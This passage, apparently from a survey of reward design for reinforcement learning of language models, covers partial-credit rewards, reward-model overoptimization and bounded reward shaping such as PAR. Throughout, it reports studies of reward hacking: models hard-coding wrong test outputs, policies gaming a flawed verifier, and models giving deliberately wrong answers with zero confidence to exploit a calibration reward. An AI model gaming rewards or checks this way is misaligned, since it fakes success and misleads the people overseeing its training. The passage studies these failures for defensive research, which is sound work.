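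The full reward in *COBALT* has two smaller parts, which bring back some of the original problem. One adds 0.1 times the new program's share of passed tests minus the best share among the earlier attempts. All 16 new programs in a group continue from the same earlier attempts, so the earlier share is a constant that GRPO cancels (apart from the effect of a cap on the total), leaving 0.1 times the new program's share. If every program in a group falls into the same stage, GRPO's normalisation magnifies this small difference to full size. The other part penalises badly formatted output and adds a small bonus for longer reasoning and certain keywords. It can also decide the ranking when the stages tie. The cap limits the total to 1, so correct programs in a valid format all receive the same reward, and the bonuses separate only the incorrect ones.

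After training, the share of problems the models solved on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, rose by 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points. But Chen and colleagues give no figures for the abandoned reward, so it is unclear how much the stages contributed. Their report that the abandoned reward failed is still useful, and it fits the earlier finding by Li, Liu and colleagues that rewarding the share of tests passed did not ultimately produce more correct programs.

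The stages did not stop the models from fitting their programs to faulty tests. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two tests for each problem, then showed the models one failing test after each attempt. For Qwen3 8B, the number of changes that made a program satisfy a wrong test rose from 229 before training to 855 afterwards, and the number of those that hard-coded the wrong output rose from 73 to 435. The count includes only programs that pass all the correct visible tests, so a model that programs better has more chances to be counted. Adding examples of misleading feedback to the training data reduced the total to 85.

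### Bonuses for well-presented mistakes

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared a binary reward with a graded one that gives credit for features of good physics. Yang, an independent researcher, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images on 2,268 physics problems, in groups of 16. The training algorithm was a relative of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way. The binary reward gives 1 for a correct final answer, with numbers allowed to differ by 1%. The graded reward adds up five parts and limits the total to the range from −1 to 1:

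| What the program checks | Reward |
|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | 1 |
| The response puts a final answer in a box | 0.10 |
| The response contains units, and the software recognises all of them | 0.15 |
| At least one fraction in the working is readable as algebra | 0.20 |
| The answer violates an energy or momentum balance by more than 5% | −0.25 |

The checks on units and algebra are weak. A response earns the credit for units by mentioning recognisable units, even if they don't suit the calculation, and the credit for algebra by including any readable fraction, even one unrelated to the problem. A wrong answer can collect up to 0.45 this way.

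A correct answer always earns at least 0.85, so the bonuses never raise a wrong answer above a correct one. They mainly rank wrong answers, which the binary reward scores equally. Yang found that the graded reward changed the relative order of 14.3% of answer pairs within groups, and in 87% of those pairs both answers were wrong.

One of Yang's examples shows how misleading the new order can be. The correct answer is 19.6 newtons, and four of eight attempts find it. The other four score as follows (the advantages are recalculated from the rewards, because the printed ones do not match them):

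| Wrong attempt | Graded reward | Advantage, binary | Advantage, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction but no units | 0.30 | −1 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units but no fraction | 0.25 | −1 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1 | −1.59 |

The answer of 19.8 is a small arithmetic slip, just outside the 1% tolerance. The graded reward penalises it twice as much as a well-presented answer that is more than double the correct value. In a group with only these four attempts, the well-presented answer would have an advantage of +1.23, so training would make it more likely. The near miss would have an advantage of exactly 0. The binary reward would produce no update for this group.

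The trained models differed most on problems that required a written answer:

| Benchmark | Before training | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |
| PhyX, 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 73.7% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
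| PhyX, 3,000 multiple-choice questions | 74.4% | 76.9% | 77.5% |

Training with the binary reward produced scores 4.9 to 8.9 points higher than training with the graded reward on three of the four open-ended benchmarks. The graded reward was slightly ahead on the others. Training with it still more than doubled the score on PhysOlym-A, a set of 500 olympiad problems, but the model learned less than it did with the simpler binary reward.

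Each column shows a single run after 60 training steps. Yang repeated only the binary run, with two more random seeds. Its scores on PhysReason varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 6.4 points) that the 8.9-point gap there is weak evidence. The gaps on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A are more convincing because the binary scores varied by only 1.5 and 1.7 points, although how much the graded scores would vary is unknown. Yang did not test the five parts separately, so the results do not show which bonus lowered the scores.

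Dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 under any reward that differs within the group. This contradicts Yang's further argument that a binary reward is better because it maximizes that variance. The ranking of wrong answers is a more plausible explanation. Giving the bonuses only to correct answers would remove the incentive this ranking creates, though the limit of 1 would then have to rise for the bonuses to have any effect.

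### Progress or a substitute for it

The ideal potential in Müller and Kudenko's experiment suggests a test for any partial credit. A state represents progress if the policy is more likely to succeed from there. To check this, a designer can collect unfinished attempts with high and low partial scores, let the policy continue each one many times, and compare the success rates. If the high-scoring attempts succeed no more often, the score measures something other than progress.

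By this standard, the stages in Li and Shi's file-operation tasks are good measures, because no agent can finish without completing them. Whether the number of passing tests is a good measure depends on the program. An agent with nine passing tests is closer to success if it has one small bug left to fix, but may not be if its program uses brute force. Recognisable units are little help in predicting whether the next line of a calculation will be right.

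When the model writes its response in one go, there is nothing left to continue, so the designer has to rely on a short training run instead.

A score that measures progress at first can stop doing so during training. Yang inspected 30 problems that the binary-trained model solved and the original model did not, and found that one recurring fault of the original was failing to commit to a boxed answer. Early in training, a bonus for boxing an answer therefore rewards a necessary step. Once every response contains a boxed answer, GRPO cancels the bonus, and the responses' rewards differ only in their other parts. Similarly, careful use of units may accompany correct reasoning in the original model's responses, but the link weakens once the policy learns to earn credit for units alone.

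A designer should therefore track partial scores and full successes separately. Li and Shi's bug-fixing agent earned increasing partial credit while fixing essentially no bugs, and its total reward alone would have looked like steady improvement.

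## Capping the score of a learned reward model

No program can check whether a summary is clear or a reply is tactful. For such tasks, designers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Training adjusts the scores $r$ until the difference between them predicts the preference:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\bigl(r(y) - r(y')\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, people should prefer it 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. The formula also sets no upper limit on scores, so a policy can keep raising its score after its answers have stopped improving. A cap removes the reward for raising the score beyond a chosen level.

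### Why high scores are the least reliable

Suppose a score is the true quality $X$ of an answer plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

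If quality and error have the same variance, an answer that scores 1 has an average quality of 0.5, and one that scores 4 has an average quality of 2. The overestimate grows with the score because higher scores tend to include larger positive errors. Expected quality still rises with the score, so if random error were the only problem, training on the score would improve quality by less than the score suggests, but it would do no harm.

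The harm arises when training moves the policy away from the kind of answers that people compared to train the reward model, because the score then tracks quality less closely. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may give ever higher scores to answers that are already far too long. Yang and colleagues add that a single number doesn't show how uncertain the reward model is, so a policy can exploit cases in which the reward model is confidently wrong.

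### How quality rises and then falls

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for people. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against a small model (the proxy) and used the large model's score as the measure of true quality. They optimised the policy either with PPO or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

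Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in true score fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e \cdot d^*$, so a policy that goes about 2.7 times as far as the best stopping point loses everything it had gained. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

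Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation. The size of the policy hardly mattered, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, in that it halted the policy sooner but did not change the true score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their settings, and that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

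*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

More comparisons push the peak back only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted KL divergence $K$:

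$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}} \quad \text{(roughly)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, the policy has learned all it can from the comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels were noise-free, although $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so applying the result to reinforcement learning is an extrapolation.

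### Stopping at a target

If quality falls beyond a certain score, training can aim for that score instead of the maximum. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call it the proxy point. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their most successful version, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while the average of each reward, $v_i$, has to equal its proxy point $\theta_i$. The training objective is

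$$\max_\pi \min_{\xi}\; v_{\text{KL}} + \sum_i \xi_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

where $v_{\text{KL}}$ is the negative KL divergence from the original model. The algorithm adjusts the weights $\xi_i$ during training. While a reward is below its target, its weight grows. If the reward overshoots, its weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. A ceiling on individual scores has no such effect, because it stops rewarding further increases but gives the policy no reason to come back.

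Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how similar a reply was to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent. They used an average of other automatic text measures as the measure of true quality. The constrained policy scored higher than PPO with fixed weights and was more stable when both were trained three times as long.

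The targets had to be fairly exact. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high brought back over-optimisation. The two rewards also influenced each other, so targets chosen jointly worked better than targets found for each reward alone. Moskovitz and colleagues developed a search that adjusts the targets during a single run, but it still needs occasional measurements of true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a reward model based on a language model. It too found the target by comparing scores with those of a more trusted model.

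### Transforming each score

A simpler approach is to transform each score before the training algorithm uses it. The table shows what five transformations do to raw scores of −2, 0, 2 and 6.

| Transformation | Formula | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling at 5 | $\min(r, 5)$ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Min-max scaling | $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
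| Running clipping, early in training | $r$ limited to $\mu \pm s$, with $\mu = 0$, $s = 2$ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Running clipping, later | the same, with $\mu = 5$, $s = 2$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log \sigma(r - r_{85})$ | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Preference As Reward (PAR) | $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores seen so far in training, here −2 and 6. Running clipping uses the running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The last two transformations compare the score with the scores of reference answers, which are answers to the same prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For PAR, the reference answer in the table scores 0. For the log-sigmoid, $r_{85}$ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference scores, here 1.

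The log-sigmoid comes from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). It has a ceiling of 0 but no floor, so it penalises very bad answers heavily. It is also useful for combining rewards, because adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one answer scores 2.2 for helpfulness and −2.2 for harmlessness, relative to the reference values, and another scores 0 on each. Their raw totals are equal, but after the transformation the first has a combined probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the second gets the higher reward. The sum of the transformed rewards therefore favours answers that are acceptable in every respect. The paper reports substantial improvements over raw scores when training a model to be both helpful and harmless.

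### A preference probability as the reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAR, based on the principles that the reward should be bounded and that it should grow quickly at first and then level off gradually.

PAR's slope shows how it follows both. One extra point of raw score adds about 0.25 to the reward when the answer scores the same as the reference, 0.10 when it scores 2 points higher and 0.002 when it scores 6 points higher. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so its answers at first score about the same as the reference, where the slope is steepest.

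The same formula is used to train the reward model, so PAR's reward is the model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. A lead of 2 points should mean an 88% chance of being preferred with any reward model, whereas a hard ceiling of 5 could be strict for one reward model and have no effect on another.

The comparison with a reference answer was essential to PAR. A plain sigmoid of the raw score did much worse. This is expected, since the zero point of the scores is arbitrary and the policy may therefore start on a flat part of the curve. By default, PAR averages the reward over ten reference answers per prompt, but one worked about as well.

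Fu and colleagues tested the first principle by varying a hard ceiling on the raw score, and found that lower ceilings reduced reward hacking. They tested the second with a curve that starts almost flat, then rises and levels off abruptly. This curve led to lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later.

### A longer safe window

The main experiment used Google's Gemma2-2B model and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of ranked answers. The reward model agreed with about 70% of the preferences in the test set. The policy trained with PPO for one pass through the prompts. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the policy's answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with answers from the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are corrected for length because judges tend to favour long answers.

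| Method | Win rate after one epoch | Win rate of best checkpoint | Average answer length after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 70.5% | 2,008 |
| Running clipping | 0.0% | 70.6% | 3,096 |
| Running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% | 1,556 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% | 1,159 |
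| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% | 1,207 |

The policy trained without reward shaping eventually wrote nonsense. Asked to outline a presentation on chip design in aerospace, it wrote about architectural mosaics, cosmic threads and celestial gardens. On a second dataset, a user asked it to compare the price of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and its answer opened with a long recommendation of the Caribbean's beaches and resorts.

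But earlier in the run, the unshaped policy had been as good as any other. Fu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and picked the one with the highest win rate on their own test prompts. On AlpacaEval, the selected checkpoints of all the methods scored between 69% and 72%. PAR's selected checkpoint scored slightly lower than its final one, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. PAR gave the designer more time to stop training before the model got worse, but it did not improve the best model.

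The benefit of capping the reward depends on how well the designer can measure quality during training. With a trustworthy judge and frequent checkpoints, stopping an unshaped run at the right moment gives the same result. If each evaluation needs human raters, a run that maintains its quality for longer is much safer. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two epochs, PAR kept its win rate while min-max scaling did not, but they still expect reward hacking to appear if training goes on long enough.

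PAR's lead over min-max scaling is also smaller than the abstract's figure of at least 5 percentage points over competing methods. The lead is 3.8 points with the length correction and 4.4 without it. The 2025 abstract of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* also mentions tests on Llama3-8B, but the January 2026 version reports results only for the 2-billion-parameter model.

### Why running clipping failed

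The policy collapsed completely under running clipping, even though it limits every score, because the limits move with the policy's scores. When scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the ceiling is 2, so an answer that scores 6 receives a reward of 2. Once the policy has raised its average to 5, the ceiling is 7, and the same answer receives the full 6. An answer slightly above the current average always receives extra reward, so training keeps pushing the score up. Subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation has the same weakness and also leaves scores unlimited.

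Min-max scaling also adapts to the scores seen so far, but it slows the policy down because its range can only widen. If the highest score rises from 6 to 14 while the lowest stays at −2, each raw point adds 0.06 to the scaled reward instead of 0.125. However, the scaled reward never levels off at high scores, which may explain why the method failed in the longer run.

PAR and min-max scaling may also succeed because they shrink the reward, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger under PPO. Fu and colleagues give one penalty coefficient for their experiments, 0.005. Dividing the scores by a range of 8 has the same effect as raising that coefficient to 0.04. Under PAR, each extra raw point adds at most 0.25 to the reward, so the penalty is at least four times as strong as with unshaped scores, and about ten times as strong once an answer leads by 2 points. In a separate test with unshaped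 scores, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the raw scores and improved the win rate.

Running clipping does not shrink the scores between its limits, so it does not strengthen the KL penalty in this way. Some of PAR's benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than from the bound or the shape of the curve. Tuning the KL coefficient separately for each method would help to settle this. The best-checkpoint results fit this explanation, since Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping and does not raise the peak.

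### Where the preference score stops being accurate

If the reward model were perfectly calibrated, a preference score of 0.8 would mean that the policy's answers beat the reference answers 80% of the time. Fu and colleagues compared the preference score during training with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two matched fairly well at first, but once the score passed about 0.8, the win rate fell while the score continued to rise.

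A preference score of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4$ raw points, where PAR's slope is still 0.16, nearly two-thirds of its maximum. The slope doesn't fall below a tenth of its maximum until the lead is about 3.7 points and the preference score is above 0.97. PAR therefore continues to reward increases above 0.8, where the scores are no longer reliable, though by smaller and smaller amounts. A designer who had measured the loss of calibration could cap the reward at 0.8, but this would require the same access to trusted judgements that Moskovitz and colleagues needed.

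Flattening the curve also weakens any other penalty applied before the transformation, and nearly cancels it for answers with very high scores. Fu and colleagues subtract a penalty for long answers from the raw score. A 2-point penalty lowers an answer's PAR reward by 0.38 if it cuts the answer's lead from 2 to 0, but by only 0.002 if it cuts the lead from 8 to 6.

### What the variance theorems establish

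Fu and colleagues support PAR with two theorems about noise in training. One concerns the return, the total reward that the critic has to predict. If every reward is between −1 and 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_t) \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A smaller variance should make the critic's task easier, and the critic's loss was lower and steadier with PAR than with unshaped scores. But the experiments used $\gamma = 1$, for which the theorem gives no limit on the variance, and even at $\gamma = 0.99$ the limit would be 10,000. PAR is given once per answer and is always between 0 and 1, so its own contribution to the variance is at most 0.25, which is a much tighter limit. The same limit applies to min-max scaling and to a binary reward, so this argument supports bounding the reward but doesn't favor the sigmoid.

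The other theorem shows that a fixed sigmoid reward gives less noisy updates than a random reward with the same average. Suppose the sigmoid gives an answer a preference score of 0.88. Training could always give a reward of 0.88, or it could give 1 with probability 0.88 and 0 otherwise. The average update is the same, but individual updates vary less with the fixed reward. The same proof would apply to a fixed log-sigmoid reward and a random one with the same average, so it does not show that the sigmoid is better than the log-sigmoid or min-max scaling. That remains a question for experiments.

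### No hacking under GRPO, in one setting

Fu and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO, using groups of five. Min-max scaling made no difference, as expected, because scaling or shifting the rewards doesn't change GRPO's advantages. PAR still had an effect because it changes the relative spacing of the scores. For example, raw scores of −2, 0, 2 and 6 give advantages of −1.18, −0.51, 0.17 and 1.52. PAR changes these to −1.46, −0.36, 0.74 and 1.08, so the policy learns less from the suspiciously high score and more from the moderately good one.

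With GRPO, PAR did only slightly better than the unshaped score, because there was no reward hacking to prevent. The win rate fell a little late in training, but so did the reward model's score. Fu and colleagues think GRPO was stable because it has no critic that large rewards could disrupt. But the falling scores suggest that the policy may never have optimised the reward hard enough to reach the range where the scores are unreliable.

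Other results show that training without a critic does not always prevent a policy from exploiting a flawed reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models against a flawed verifier using GRPO, which has no critic. Over five seeds, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run used only 320 sampled answers. The test was harsh because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so the policy did not have to discover the flaw.

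Learned reward models can also be a problem under GRPO. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, without any regularisation, this training left the win rate of a 0.5-billion-parameter model at 12.8% and raised that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 20.6% to 21.7%. Only the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved much, from 26.3% to 44.2%. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that GRPO can make the problem worse by amplifying unreliable scores, because dividing by the standard deviation treats every score in a group as equally trustworthy.

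### Finding the scores that mislead

PAR limits all high scores in the same way, even those of excellent answers. Several alternative methods try to distinguish deserved high scores from undeserved ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* takes the reward model's uncertainty into account, and reports less reward hacking and better answers on three preference datasets. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of image and video generation, describes a similar method called GARDO. It penalises only samples for which the reward model is very uncertain, on the grounds that reward hacking often occurs there.

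*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) instead changes the reward model to make it rely less on features that merely accompany good answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the preference reward model as the main reward for open-ended tasks and adds penalties that change over time.

Improving the reward model does not always work better than reshaping its scores. Fu and colleagues tested one method that penalised large scores during reward model training and another that trained separate outputs for quality and length. Policies trained with either method had a win rate of 0% after one epoch. The second method was meant to remove the influence of length, but it produced the longest answers of all, with an average length of 3,672. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win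 rate of 60.7%. PAR leaves the reward model unchanged, so a designer can combine it with a better reward model.

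## What a ceiling on reward does not prevent

A designer might bound a reward to limit the reward from an extreme exploit, to keep learning stable, or to remove the incentive to keep raising the score. The experiments with PAR could not separate these effects. They can be examined separately in work on other kinds of reward, where a bound is best at limiting the reward from an exploit.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

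Let the score of an answer be its true value plus an error, which a KL penalty is supposed to keep harmless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors make the scores heavy-tailed, meaning that very high scores become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Their proof constructs a policy that exploits this:

1. Pick a high threshold $t$, and let $q$ be the probability that the original model's answer scores above it.
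2. Raise that probability to $p = c/t$ for some constant $c$, and scale down all other answers in proportion.
3. Each favoured answer scores more than $t$, so together they add more than $p \cdot t = c$ to the average.

The KL divergence of the new policy from the original is

$$p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The table gives its value for $c = 10$, with one heavy tail and one light (exponential) tail.

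| Threshold $t$ | New share of answers above it | KL if $q = t^{-3}$ (heavy) | KL if $q = e^{-t}$ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

The average score rises by about 10 or more in every row. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, and since $c$ can be any number, no penalty coefficient is large enough to prevent the rise in score. Nearly all the policy's answers are the same as before, so their true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. However, they also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

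The first proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. When they used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and add less than 0.03 to the average reward, though a better search might find worse cases.

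Over-optimisation can occur even when errors in the reward are not heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in their experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of quality, so that whatever raised the error also made the answers worse. Cutting off extreme scores would not remove that connection.

### What a bounded reward changes

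If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the proof breaks at its third step, because a rare answer can add no more than its own probability to the average. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives a general limit for a policy $\pi$ and an original model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

At a KL divergence of 0.0003, the average reward can rise by at most 0.012.

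When reward has a ceiling, an exploit must be common to raise the average reward much, but training can make it common. Suppose the original model produces an exploit worth 1 once in a million answers, and all its other answers earn 0.2. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy uses the exploit 0.3% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it uses the exploit 90% of the time. The ceiling makes a KL penalty effective again only if the penalty is strong enough, and many GRPO implementations have no penalty at all.

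The bound also has to apply to each answer's reward. If the designer caps the average reward instead, a few extreme answers can bring the average close to the cap while the rest stay unchanged, and the KL penalty favours this policy. The proxy points of Moskovitz and colleagues are targets for averages, so they would not by themselves protect against a heavy-tailed score.

Capping each reward is a drawback when extreme outcomes can really happen. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward gives the agent no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

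*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making very rare answers common. With the order-2 version, the penalties for the heavy-tailed policies in the table would be 9.2, 11.5 and 18.4, growing with the threshold instead of shrinking toward zero. The paper proves that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence rules out unlimited reward when the tails are sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but none as heavy as $t^{-3}$.

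### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also have a ceiling and go wrong because it has no floor. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer together with a confidence $q$ that the answer is right. A binary reward encourages overconfident guessing, because a lucky guess earns the full reward. Their reward subtracts a penalty called the Brier score. With $r = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

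$$r - (q - r)^2$$

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more on average.

The log score also makes honesty the best choice. It adds $\ln q$ to the reward when the answer is correct and $\ln(1-q)$ when it is wrong. The best expected reward is

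$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) = p - H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). This reward never exceeds 1, but it falls without limit as the model becomes more certain of a wrong answer or more doubtful of a right one. A model can avoid the risk by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns exactly 0. An honest attempt earns less than that, on average, whenever $p$ is between 0 and about 0.65.

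*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a wider range of rewards. The table shows the best expected reward for five of them.

| Reward | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.65$ | $p = 0.8$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1 |
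| Correctness and log score | 0 | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier penalty | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 1 |

Doubling the Brier penalty leaves the reward bounded, but a deliberately wrong answer then earns more on average than an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. The hybrid reward is $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It has no lower bound, but greater accuracy always raises the expected reward. Boundedness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make such a reward safe.

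The gap between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer at the same stated confidence determines whether greater accuracy can lower the expected reward. When the model reports its confidence honestly, the slope of the best expected reward at accuracy $p$ equals this gap at confidence $p$, so greater accuracy never lowers the expected reward if the gap is never negative. Tan and colleagues show that, for rewards that encourage honest confidence, the gap never decreases as confidence rises, so a designer only has to check it near zero confidence. Near zero, the gap is 0 for the single Brier penalty and for the hybrid, and −1 for the double penalty. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 2 would fix the double penalty, but no finite reward would fix the log score, because its gap falls without limit as confidence approaches zero. The usefulness of a bound on a secondary reward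 therefore depends on how large the main reward is relative to it.

### Deliberately wrong answers in practice

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on a guessing game. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the log score, it answered "−1", which is not one of the options, with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question. Its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. The model did not have to discover this response, because the prompt had mentioned it.

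The same exploit did not appear on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness and log score | 59.5% | 0.07 |

The questions were hard enough for the exploit to increase reward. Two-thirds of the training questions lacked at least one of the paragraphs needed to answer them, and on held-out questions of this kind, the models trained with the other two rewards were right only 44% to 46% of the time. Perhaps the model seldom tried answering wrongly on purpose because nothing in the prompt suggested it. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and model size. Tan and colleagues later found that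 models exploited such rewards selectively on practical datasets, while rewards without the incentive were resistant to this.

Damani and colleagues continued training the model that correctness-only training had brought to 63.0% accuracy, this time with only the Brier penalty, which lies between −1 and 0. Accuracy fell to 0%, as the model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the response that assesses and states the confidence, accuracy was 62.0%. The bound was the same in both runs, but in the second the reward could not change the answer.

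### A capped reward that agents could collect directly

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested a capped reward under which giving up earns less than trying, unlike in the guessing game. Metoyer trained small networks with PPO in two grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving either task earns up to 1, and slightly less for each step taken.

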